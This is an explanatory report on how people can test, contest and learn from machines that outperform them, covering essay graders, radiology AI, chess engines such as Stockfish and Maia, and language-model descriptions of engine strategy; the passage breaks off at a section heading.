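# How people can question, correct and communicate with machines that outperform them

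## Questioning a machine that performs better than you

Computer programs now play chess, grade school essays and read some kinds of medical image as well as people do, or better. Most of them show little of how they reached a result. A chess program displays a move and a number, and an essay grader gives a score. The people who receive these results sometimes have good reason to doubt one. Researchers in computing, medicine, education and law have studied what these people can find out from the machine, who they can raise an objection with, and whether the objection changes anything.

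A machine is superhuman if it does better than the best people on a stated task by a stated measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids more accurately than the most capable scientists. AlphaFold does only this sort of work, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes such single-domain systems from a machine that would far exceed people at virtually everything. Looser claims are common. A machine can beat the average of a group without beating its best member, and "human-level" often means level with whoever took part in the comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that researchers tend to recruit people who are easy to get, such as graduate students.

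A machine is opaque if its user cannot tell by examining it why it produced an output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a person might be able to understand it but lacks the training, or if it has too many connections for anyone to work through. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because nobody can say how its inner layers relate to the task. Programs that learn from large datasets are usually opaque in both ways. Opacity also depends on the user, since a beginner may learn nothing from a list of moves that a grandmaster fully understands.

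An end user is anyone who uses a system's output or is affected by it but did not build the system. A teacher or doctor who works with the output sees many results, can compare them, and can often set one aside. A student or patient sees only the result about himself, perhaps without ever seeing the program, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. A chess player who runs her lost game through a program is partly in both positions. End users also differ in expertise. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, describe experts who accept a machine's superiority too late and novices who assume it too early. They also consider it problematic to have a machine supervised by ordinary users, who may not know enough to tell good advice from bad.

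### How to tell who is better

In chess, results settle who is better. A player's rating depends on whom the player can beat, and chess programs, called engines, consistently beat the best humans. Chignell and colleagues use the word "mastery" only for superiority that nobody disputes, and chess is their clearest case.

An automated scoring engine is a program that learns from essays people have graded and predicts the grade a person would give. Texas uses one to grade written answers in its state tests. No contest can settle what grade an essay deserves, so anyone who wants to check the engine has to compare its grades with human ones. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement by chance. It penalises a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through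 Context Engineering* (2026) notes that kappa treats the human grade as correct. A disagreement therefore lowers the engine's kappa even when the human grader made the mistake.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) estimates how closely a scoring program can agree with human grades that contain error. It treats each grade as a true score, meaning the grade that graders would give on average, plus random error. Let T be the true score and Y the average of two graders' marks. Even a program that predicted T perfectly could agree with Y only up to about √ρ, where ρ = Var(T)/Var(Y), the share of the variation in Y that comes from true scores. On one task in a public collection of graded essays, the two human graders agreed with each other at 0.72, while a program built on BERT, an older language model, agreed with their combined grade at 0.80. The program's figure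 can be higher because combining two grades cancels some of the error in each, which makes the combined grade an easier target than either grader alone. The ceiling for this task was about 0.92, and a program exactly as error-prone as one human grader would have reached 0.78.

The program predicted the pooled judgement slightly better than a single grader would have, which is a real but narrow advantage. The true score is an average of human opinion, so no program can be more accurate than graders as a group. If graders share a bias, such as a liking for long essays, the true score contains that bias, and a program that reproduces it will look accurate. A program can be faster, cheaper or more consistent than people, but it can hardly be shown to judge essays better than they do.

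With medical images, a biopsy or the patient's later history can show whether the doctor or the machine was right. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers from 17 countries each assess a share of the prostate scans from 360 men. Tissue samples confirmed clinically significant cancer, and at least three years of follow-up confirmed its absence. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI system alone scored 0.947. Readers scored 0.882 alone and 0.916 with the system's output, so the output helped them, but they still did worse than the system alone. The readers' figures are averages, so they show that the system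 outperformed the typical reader, but not whether it outperformed the best ones.

The length of follow-up can also affect whether radiologists or AI systems look better. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander et al., 2025) compared three AI systems with the original readings of Swedish breast-screening images. The radiologists had caught 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the image and outperformed all three systems. They had caught 54% of those diagnosed within 36 months, which was level with the systems. This is probably because cancers that radiologists miss are seldom diagnosed within a year, so a short follow-up leaves out most of their misses.

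A machine's success on one imaging task is weak evidence that it will outperform radiologists on another. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, two radiologists found 90–94% of the nodules and masses on routine chest scans, while two commercial systems found 80–89% and raised more false alarms. Even on a single task, the result can depend on the measure. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, the program caught 81.7% of cases of a bowel blockage in children, while three radiologists together caught 49.7%. Two of the three were somewhat better than the program at clearing children who did not have the condition, though chance could explain the difference. For broken bones on X-rays, the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found inconsistent results,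 and the study that checked the answers against CT scans favoured the radiologist.

### What an objection from the weaker party is worth

Suppose the machine really is better. Why should anyone listen to a user who is wrong more often than it is?

Here is an invented example. On a yes/no question the machine is right 95% of the time and the user 80%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the user is just as likely to be right on the cases the machine gets wrong as on all the others. Out of 1,000 cases:

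| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 760 | 40 |
| User wrong | 190 | 10 |

The user and the machine disagree in 190 + 40 = 230 cases, or 23%. The machine is wrong in 40 of those 230, about 17%, compared with 5% overall, so an objection from this user more than triples the probability that the machine is wrong. Agreement lowers that probability to 1.3%, or 10 of 770 cases.

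The user is wrong in 190 of the 230 disagreements, so always siding with her would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%. But a check that correctly identified who was right in each disagreement would raise it to 99%. This imbalance is typical. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its question sets, cases where the machine was right and the human wrong far outnumbered the reverse. The difficulty is picking out the few cases where the human is right and the machine is wrong.

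*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves when a human can improve on a more accurate machine by overruling it. Assuming the final decision follows both whenever they agree, the combination beats the machine alone if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human overrules it. For our invented user, that share starts at 17%.

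Real doctors have trouble meeting that standard. In one of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists judged knee scans alone, then saw the output of a simulated AI, then made a final decision. In 440 cases they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and they were right in 202 of those. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% before they saw the AI's output and 80% for the AI alone. In all four datasets where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors' final decisions were still less accurate than the AI's.

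The arithmetic changes if errors are not independent. Keep the invented user at 80%, but let her go wrong on 40 of the machine's 50 errors instead of 10. Now she catches only 10 machine errors and disagrees wrongly in 160 cases, so the machine is wrong in 10 of 170 disagreements. That is 6%, barely above the 5% she would assume without any objection. Her agreement is worth almost nothing either, since the machine is wrong in 40 of the 830 cases where they concur. To treat such agreement as independent confirmation is a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. Shared errors are easy to come by: *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) mentions visual artefacts and particular groups of patients as things that can mislead human and model alike. (With more than two possible answers the sums change again, because both parties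 can be wrong and still disagree.)

Both patterns appear in the counts that Campagner and colleagues published. In the knee study, the simulated AI was wrong in 20% of all cases and 44% of disagreements, almost exactly the rate that independent errors would produce. In a study of heart traces, it was wrong in 30% of all cases and 32% of disagreements, where independent errors would have produced 38%, so the doctors could learn little from an objection.

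People may be more likely to repeat a machine's errors after seeing its answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the majority or most common answer of three raters on each. Without the help of a language model, these groups of three were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those the model got wrong. When raters saw three candidate answers from the model with a short rationale for each, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions it got wrong. The comparison does not establish that seeing the model's answers caused the drop, and the model was only about as accurate as the people. Still, it suggests that a user's objection is most useful when formed before seeing the machine's answer.

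### Six channels

An objection is therefore a reason to look again. This requires a channel, meaning any route by which user and machine pass information, and there are six of these.

| Channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Showing | A chess engine displays the moves it expects from both sides. |
| Asking | A student asks why his essay lost a mark for organisation. |
| Testing | A player enters her own move and watches how the engine's number changes. |
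| Contesting | A student asks for a new grade from someone with the power to change the old one. |
| Correcting | A doctor marks a bone spur that a program found in an X-ray as not there, and the program revises its diagnosis. |
| Teaching | A grandmaster studies positions chosen to convey an idea that a chess program uses and people do not. |

The division between asking, testing, correcting and contesting draws on *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021), which uses 222 papers to sort the questions users have about such systems. A user who asks "Why did the system do X?" receives information. When she asks "What if conditions changed?" she is experimenting, and when she asks "How can I tell the system why it was wrong?" she is trying to give the machine information. Unlike the other three, contesting can bypass the machine. A patient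 who never sees the program cannot test or correct it, but he can still complain to the hospital.

A machine's explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which means it sounds right but does not describe what actually drove the output. Suppose an essay-scoring engine that responds mostly to length is paired with a program that writes comments, and a student is told that his essay "needs more evidence". He replaces two weak sentences with solid evidence of the same length, and the score does not change. The comment was plausible and may have been good advice, but it did not describe the grading. The student learned this by testing the comment, and could not have learned it by reading the comment more closely. Eiband and colleagues report a related term, soundness, for the truthfulness of an explanation. They distinguish it from completeness, which means covering the whole system,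 so a sound explanation can still leave out most of the system.

Campagner and colleagues point to a growing literature on the risk that persuasive explanations make people defer more. Deferring to a wrong output is over-reliance. In the invented example, if explanations persuaded the user in all 230 disagreements, the user would also abandon the 40 objections that were correct.

A one-off correction changes a single output, while a lasting correction changes how the machine treats later cases. If a grader makes a one-off correction to one student's mark, the engine scores the next essay just as before. Users who have found a real fault will usually want a lasting correction, since otherwise they must catch the same error again. But the invented user is wrong in 190 of her 230 objections. A mistaken one-off correction spoils one result, whereas turning all her objections into lasting rules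 would introduce far more errors than it fixed.

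## Chess engines: scores, lines of play and trying your own move

A player who loads a position into a chess engine sees a score, a main line and usually a ranked list of alternatives. The score is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The main line gives the best moves for both sides as far as the engine has calculated. Each alternative has its own score and line. If the top move scores +120 and the move she wanted to play scores +20, the player knows that her move is about a pawn worse, but not what the top move achieves that hers doesn't.

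Even the cost is hard to read. Lichess, a free chess website that analyses its users' games with the engine Stockfish, considers centipawns useful for developing engines and poor for human comprehension. Losing 300 of them is a major blunder in an equal position but hardly matters in a game that is already won. Lichess therefore converts the score into a chance of winning:

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp))

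Here cp is the score in centipawns from the player's side. At +100, e^(−0.368) is about 0.69, so W = 1/1.69, or about 0.59. W is about 0.75 at +300, 0.90 at +600 and 0.96 at +900. Because the curve flattens, slipping from 0 to −300 lowers W by 25 percentage points, while slipping from +900 to +600 lowers it by only 6.

These percentages depend on whose games they come from. Lichess uses games between players rated about 2300, far above most of its users, so a beginner with a score of +300 should not expect to win three times in four. The two sides' chances always add up to 1, which leaves no share for draws, so W is better read as an average result in which a draw counts as half a win. A user on the site's forum, in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, points out that Stockfish's own documentation gives a one-pawn lead about a 50% chance of winning and nearly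 a 50% chance of a draw. That would be an average result of about 0.75, compared with Lichess's 0.59. A forum post is weak evidence, but the gap would make sense if engines turn small advantages into wins more reliably than people do.

Lichess also grades each move for accuracy, based on how much it reduces W, the player's estimated winning chances. A move that lowers the evaluation from 0 to −300 centipawns scores 31%, while one that lowers it from +900 to +600 scores 75%. Lichess warns users that Stockfish can judge whether a move is sound but not how difficult it was to find.

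### Playing the move you believe in

A player who cannot see why her move is bad can play it against the engine. The engine plays its strongest reply. She looks for a move that gets her out of trouble, and the engine replies again. When she runs out of ideas, she takes back a move or two and tries something else.

An old opening trap illustrates this. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nd4, Black has left a central pawn undefended. The player, who has White, wants to know why she should not take it.

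| The player tries | Black's reply |
|---|---|
| The knight takes the pawn (4.Nxe5). | The queen comes out and attacks both the knight and the pawn on g2 (4…Qg5). |
| The knight takes a second pawn, attacking queen and rook (5.Nxf7). | The queen takes the pawn on g2 and attacks White's rook (5…Qxg2). |
| The rook steps aside (6.Rf1). | The queen takes another pawn, with check (6…Qxe4+). |
| The bishop blocks the check (7.Be2). | The knight gives checkmate (7…Nf3). |
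| She takes that back and blocks with the queen (7.Qe2). | The knight takes the queen (7…Nxe2). |
| She goes back to move 5 and retreats the knight (5.Nf3). | The queen takes on g2 anyway, and White loses material. |

Although the engine has supplied only moves, after a few minutes of this she can probably explain that the black queen attacks two things at once and White cannot comfortably save both.

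Testing works here because chess has some features that few other fields share. The rules are exact, so nobody can dispute what follows from a move. The player can take a move back without penalty, and a lost queen or a checkmate needs no interpretation. She also doesn't have to trust the engine, because she can check the refutation on the board. The moves that beat her are the real grounds for the engine's verdict, whereas she would have to wonder whether an explanation in words described those grounds accurately.

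Trying a move also lets the user explore positions that the engine's main line leaves out. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) describes an engine as an implicit complete strategy, with a move for every position that could arise. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow around 1.5 million sequences. Nobody can read them all, but the user can play her own move to see the branch that puzzles her.

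The engine does not give her a reason that carries over to other positions. From the trap above, she might learn to look for queen moves that attack two things at once. But everything the engine showed her fits equally well with a narrower lesson, never to take that particular pawn in that opening, which will help her in very few games.

Quiet positions are harder still. Suppose that her move lowers the score from +40 to −20, but she plays on for ten moves without losing anything. Nothing that has happened in the game shows her why the score fell. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who has spent years studying engine games, makes a similar distinction in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview by Derek Metcalf in The Gradient. He says that tools that flag clear tactical blunders work very well and are enough for very weak players. In subtler positions, he finds that engines bring out the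 key points "but never the actual key point itself".

Sadler finds the key point of a position by testing on a larger scale. He has engines play many games from that position under different conditions ("try this, try that") and looks for what the successful games have in common, perhaps that one side has to exchange queens. Testing can therefore reveal a reason that applies to other positions, but it took a grandmaster to recognise it.

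Could the user look inside the engine instead? Older versions of Stockfish judged a position by a formula that programmers had written by hand, adding up such things as the number of pawns, the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces. Anyone could read it. Sadler says that this formula got a lot wrong at first sight, and that the search, which works through millions of positions, then corrected the errors. Reading the formula would therefore have explained little about the moves the engine chose. Leela, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, relies more on a large neural network's judgement of the position. Sadler estimated that it plays like a strong International Master even without looking ahead, and that judgement is what he would like people to learn from. (Researchers have since tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to grandmasters.)

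This testing doesn't change the engine. Entering a move can make it search that branch more deeply and revise the score, sometimes in the user's favour, but it will evaluate the next position just as it would have before. A player who disagrees with an engine is almost always trying to find her own mistake. Strong players no longer expect to correct engines, and *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) quotes the grandmaster Vincent Keymer as saying that human players can't any more.

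### Thompson's table and Deep Blue's logs

In 1977 a group of chess masters had everything that makes testing work, but it did not help them. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reproduces an account of the episode by Donald Michie, an early researcher in artificial intelligence. At a computing congress in Toronto, Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program that played a single endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had made the computer work out what to do in every possible position and store the answers in a table. The four pieces can be arranged on a chessboard in about 15 million ways, so this was a large but finite job for a computer of the time.

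Thompson invited International Masters to take the queen and show how to win. They failed, even after many attempts. The program defended in ways that seemed bizarre to them, such as moving the rook away from its own king. They wanted to ask for its strategy, but neither the program nor Thompson could give one, and the answer was always "It's in the table."

The table held the right move for every position, and looking up an entry would have shown exactly what drove the program's choice. That would not have helped the masters, who needed a plan or rule of thumb that covered many positions at once, because the program could play perfectly without one. Michie did not mind this much in a game, but he worried about two supervisors watching an automated factory or a defence system that suddenly does something as odd as separating king and rook. They have to decide whether it has broken down, and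 they get the same useless answer.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Anicker reports that Kasparov was sure a human player had helped the machine choose a move but could never prove it. By the usual account, he demanded the logs of Deep Blue's calculations, which IBM withheld during the match and published later.

Anicker argues that his suspicion was perfectly plausible at the time, though it sounds odd today. Engines of that period examined more than ten million positions per turn, against perhaps a hundred for a grandmaster, but they were poor at long-term planning, so a little human advice could have made Deep Blue stronger. Twenty years later, Anicker writes, human intervention could only have made an engine play worse.

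Logs are good evidence for a question like Kasparov's because they can show which moves a program considered and how it scored them. This helps establish whether a move came from the program at all. Kasparov could not have learned from them why the move was strong in terms that a chess player uses. He also had to request them from the opponent he was accusing, which put him in a much weaker position than a player at home who can run Stockfish as often as she likes.

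### Disagreeing without an argument

In a 2026 interview with Theo Wait of Lichess at the Candidates Tournament, five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people have lost the ability to argue with engines. He thought they could still disagree, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". Cui and colleagues quote the remark and place it at 24:58 in the video. Lichess's published written excerpts do not include it.

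A player who tells her coach that her bishop will be strong in ten moves may persuade him, or he may point out what she has overlooked. A chess engine doesn't accept reasons as input, so she can't argue with it and can only give it another move to evaluate.

Anicker studied about 271 hours of expert commentary from broadcasts of world championship matches and candidates tournaments between 2013 and 2024. In 2013 the commentators worked without engines, and any viewer with a computer at home could refute them. From 2014 broadcasts had a standard evaluation bar beside the board, which shows how far the engine favours one side but not which moves it recommends. Commentators take their first clue from the bar and quickly withdraw an opinion when the bar contradicts it. When they praise a move that the engine does not rate highly, they tend to add a qualification. Anicker counted "practically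 speaking" 24 times and "from a human point of view" 5 times.

Players feel the same gap when they prepare for games. Anand told Lichess that someone who takes up an unfamiliar opening and just follows the engine's suggestions is "60% of the way" there. He thinks a player can now learn an opening in hours, whereas a grandmaster of an earlier generation spoke of six months. Getting the rest of the way is harder, and NDTV's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026) quotes him asking how anyone can make sense of 20 or 30 new conclusions every day. Anicker describes players who memorise an engine's moves but go wrong soon after their opponent leaves the expected line, because they never understood what the moves were for.

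Anand's remark is probably too strong for tactical positions, where trying a few moves usually reveals the reason. It fits quiet positions much better, though Sadler's method suggests that an expert with enough time can sometimes work out a reason there too. A commentator has only seconds to do this, and a player at the board has no engine.

The engine's top move is best for a player who will follow it up perfectly. A club player might do better with a slightly worse move that leads to positions she can handle, but a standard engine can't identify that move.

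### Maia: predicting what people will play

To answer that question, an engine needs a model of how people play. The usual way to make an engine suit weaker opponents is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. This makes the engine easier to beat, but many players felt that it did not make it play any more like a human. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested that impression in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

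"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" measured how often an engine chose the human player's move in positions from real Lichess games. It used nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. The test sets left out the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

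They also built an engine for the purpose, called Maia. It uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero and Leela, but those learn by playing against themselves, while Maia learned from human games to predict the next human move, good or bad. There are nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from a single rating band.

| Engines | Share of human moves matched | Which players they match best |
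|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 versions with limited search depth | 33–41% | Always the strongest players in the test |
| Leela, 8 versions from different stages of training | Up to 46% | Little difference between levels |
| Maia, 9 versions | 46–53% | Players close to the level the version learned from |

Surprisingly, even a heavily restricted version of Stockfish predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. The version that best predicted weak players' moves was one of the strongest. A restricted engine loses about as often as a weak player, but it makes different mistakes.

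Maia predicts a move without search. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added search, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it the previous six moves by each side raised the rate by about 3 points. They also trained a separate network to predict blunders, meaning moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. This network clearly outperformed the methods they compared it with.

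With a match rate of 53%, Maia is wrong about nearly half of all moves. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. The versions for different ratings are also more alike than one might expect. Those for 1100 and 1900 predict the same move 65% of the time.

With Maia, a user can now compare the best move with the moves that players at her own level, and players rated a few hundred points higher, usually choose. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) notes that such models give a probability for every move, so they can also show how typical a move is of a given level. A mistake that most of her peers make probably calls for different practice from one that hardly anyone makes. However, Maia does not explain the mistake, and a high match rate is not evidence that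 anyone learns faster with it.

Because each version of Maia learned separately, the predictions could be inconsistent from one level to the next. Maia-2, from 2024, handles all levels in a single model. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that the model receives the position and each player's rating category, one of 11 ranging from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Each category has its own learned list of numbers that affects which features of the board the network attends to. A user can keep the same position, change only the rating, and see the predicted move change.

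The next version, Maia-3, appears in *Chessformer* (2026). It learned from fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, resampled so that every skill level counted equally. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves to date.

Other work fits the model to one person. According to *Matilda*, adjusting the original Maia to a single player raised the match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games the adjustment failed, and the general model was often better. Maia4All, from 2026, needs only about 20 games. It compares the new player with a pool of prototype players, each with around 2,500 games on record, and starts from those who resemble the new player, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). The same paper argues against using match rates as the main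 measure, because people's play varies naturally and a single predicted move per position cannot capture that.

### Weaker engines that make better partners

Knowing what a weaker player will do helps a stronger partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked whether an engine could choose moves that a weaker partner can follow up. They call an engine skill-compatible if a much weaker player could take over from it at any point and still do well.

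They tested this in two forms of team chess. In the tag-team game, each side has a strong engine and a weak one that cannot consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays. In "hand and brain", which people also play for fun, the stronger partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker one chooses a move for that type of piece. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better.

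The weak partner on both teams was the 1100 version of Maia, whose level is around the 20th percentile on Lichess. One team paired it with Leela, in a reduced form that still plays at an estimated rating of 3050, above any human player. The other paired it with one of three new engines:

- The tree engine is Maia with a search added. It looks ahead by assuming that everyone will play the way Maia predicts.
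- The expector has models of the other players in the game. In the tag-team version it considers every way the next two coin tosses could fall and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain it does the same over the moves its partner is likely to choose with each type of piece.
- The attuned engine is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

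The figures below are shares of the available points won against Leela's team, with a draw counting as half a point, so 50% would mean the teams were equal. The last column shows how the tag-team version of each engine did against Leela in ordinary chess, with no partners.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
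| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three new engines lost badly to Leela on their own but beat it with a weak partner. A second Maia in the strong partner's place did terribly (bottom row), which rules out the explanation that any weaker engine would play better with Maia.

In its games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's. They lost 1.37 percentage points of winning chance on average, against 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lost 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team, so the expector's team gained more from the weak player's moves than it lost from the expector's.

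That gap may have arisen because the expector led its partner into positions that are easy to play, or because it led the opposing Maia into traps. Hamade and colleagues built one version that only helped its partner, which scored 57.0%, and another that only set traps, which scored 62.5%. In hand and brain, the expector was the only one of the three engines whose partner played better moves than it would have chosen alone. The tree engine scored best in that game but made its partner's moves slightly worse. The headline figures therefore overstate how considerate these engines are as teammates, because much of what they measure is skill at exploiting the weaker opponent.

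The advantage also depends on designing the engine for the right partner. An expector designed for the 1100 version of Maia scored 53.0% in the tag-team game when its partners and opponents were the 1900 version. The tree engine's score fell to 41.5%, perhaps because stronger players avoid its traps. Engines designed for the 1900 version still scored above 50% with the 1100 version, so overestimating the partner seems safer than underestimating it. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a version of Stockfish that was weakened to the same strength but made different kinds of mistakes, the expector and the attuned engine both dropped to 44.0%.

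Every partner in these experiments was a program. The closest to real people were 23 models, each fitted to the games of one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. An expector that knew only the general Maia for the nearest rating had a median score of 53.3% with these models, and it reliably outscored Leela with 18 of the 23. This is modest but encouraging evidence that a partner's rating can be enough information for an expector.

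It still assumes that Maia plays like a person in positions created by an engine, which may differ from those in the games Maia learned from. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked this in games where Maia and Leela together faced Stockfish. Maia's moves showed most of the human habits the paper looked for, but not the known human reluctance to move pieces backwards. Hamade and colleagues say the natural next step is to run experiments with human players.

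They also propose using their framework to define a machine's action as interpretable if, and only if, a weaker player can find an effective way to continue from it. Anyone can measure this, and the definition applies even to moves that have no short explanation, of which chess may have many. But it leaves out what Anand missed, since a player could continue well from such a move and still be unable to say why it was good, or to find a similar one without the engine.

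## Putting a chess engine's plan into words

An engine's plan is exact but hard to read. Suppose a winning idea takes three moves by White and two replies by Black. Black has about 35 legal replies each time, so a plan that covers them all contains about 2,500 moves, even if it lists only the best move for White in each position. A concept such as "king safety" or "knight fork" is much easier to read, but a player can't work out from the concept alone which piece to move.

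Cui and colleagues looked for something in between, through a task they call chess strategy verbalization. They want a description in ordinary language that is short enough to read and exact enough for a player who follows it to find the engine's moves, even when the opponent leaves the main line.

### Describing part of the tree

The method begins with a puzzle, a position with a fixed number of moves to play. Stockfish finds the player's best move. It then keeps only the opponent's three strongest replies, finds the player's best answer to each, and repeats this until the puzzle ends. In the example above, this pruning leaves 25 of about 2,500 moves. A language model then receives the position and the pruned tree of moves, with an instruction to describe the strategy briefly enough for another player to follow.

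One puzzle depends on a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. A children's chess book gives the solution in one sentence: White gives up the queen on d5, then wins it back with a fork on c7 and comes out a piece ahead. OpenAI's model o3 gives a longer description, with the same first move, three replies for Black and White's answer to each. It also refers to a black pawn on d5, where there is actually a knight.

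A description of a plan can sound right but leave out the reply that matters, so Cui and colleagues test descriptions by having a player use them. The player makes a move and then has to answer each of the opponent's three strongest replies. Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions, and play continues from the one that is worst for the player. The player's score is Lichess's estimate, from 0 to 1, of their chance of winning from the final position.

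Noughts and crosses shows why a single reply is not enough. One strategy is to complete or block a line whenever possible, and otherwise to prefer the centre, then a corner, then a side. A player who follows it draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner.

In most of the tests, the players were language models solving 100 puzzles from Lichess. The table gives the average scores of o3 and of a weaker chess player, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. o3 wrote the descriptions in both rows that include them.

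| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description based on those concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description based on the pruned tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The pruned tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Naming the concepts helped the weaker model but not o3. A description based on the concepts helped the weaker model more, partly because o3 had added moves of its own. Such moves can be wrong. In one puzzle, both models recommended capturing with the black queen, when Black's only legal capture was with the king.

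Descriptions based on the tree helped both models a lot, nearly as much as the tree itself. They were also far more compact. In one short puzzle, including five opposing replies instead of one nearly quadrupled the number of moves in the tree but only doubled the length of the text. In longer puzzles, the models sometimes kept the text short by leaving out whole branches.

Cui and colleagues also had each model criticise and rewrite its own descriptions. This raised the score for o3's descriptions to 0.851 with o3 as the player, level with the score for the tree itself, but lowered the score for gpt-oss-120b's descriptions from 0.795 to 0.678. One of gpt-oss-120b's rewritten descriptions recommends the right move but then describes Black's game as lost, although the move leaves Black a rook ahead.

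These scores partly reflect how well the models play. In Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly, it scored 0.453 when given the full tree, while best play would have scored 0.651. It would have done better by looking up each move, so it was probably treating the tree as a set of hints.

### Thirty students

For the human test, Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students and took 30 puzzles from the children's book. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The matching of puzzles to conditions differed across three groups, so every puzzle appeared under all three conditions.

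| What the students received | Score against three replies | Score on the main line only |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Machine text | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| The book's text | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of text helped, but the students remained far from the best possible score. The machine text raised scores by 0.152 on the main line, but by only 0.076 when the opponent could choose among three replies. The gain from the book's text fell less, from 0.121 to 0.094.

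That is a little surprising, because o3 was describing a tree with three replies at every turn, while the book tends to give only the key idea. Perhaps a student who understands the fork can work out what to do when Black avoids it, whereas one following a list has to find the right entry and trust it. The false details in some machine texts may also have hurt. One student noticed them, and Cui and colleagues think such details can lead a player to the wrong move.

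The overall scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.13. If that is variation between students, each average has a standard error of about 0.13/√30, or 0.024. The gain over no text is then probably real, but the 0.018 difference between the book and the machine could easily be due to chance, as could the machine's lead on the main line. Comparing each student's own scores across conditions would be more precise, but the published tables give only averages and spreads. Only 25 students reported a chess rating, too few to tell whether beginners and stronger players need different texts.

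The scoring was also slightly lenient. It stopped at a student's first wrong move in the branch being examined, so mistakes that might have followed did not count.

When o3 took the same test, it scored higher with its own text than with the book's, both on the main line (0.722 versus 0.646) and against three replies (0.619 versus 0.588). Anyone who had used o3 in place of the students would have concluded that the machine text was better on both measures.

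These descriptions include the moves that Stockfish would choose, which in a tactical puzzle largely explain why an idea works. They do not cover how Stockfish evaluated the positions, and a remark such as "the king is safe" is the language model's own interpretation. Cui and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles, where good and bad play lead to very different results. Quiet positions, where players most need help, would be a harder test.

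### Reasons that last beyond the puzzle

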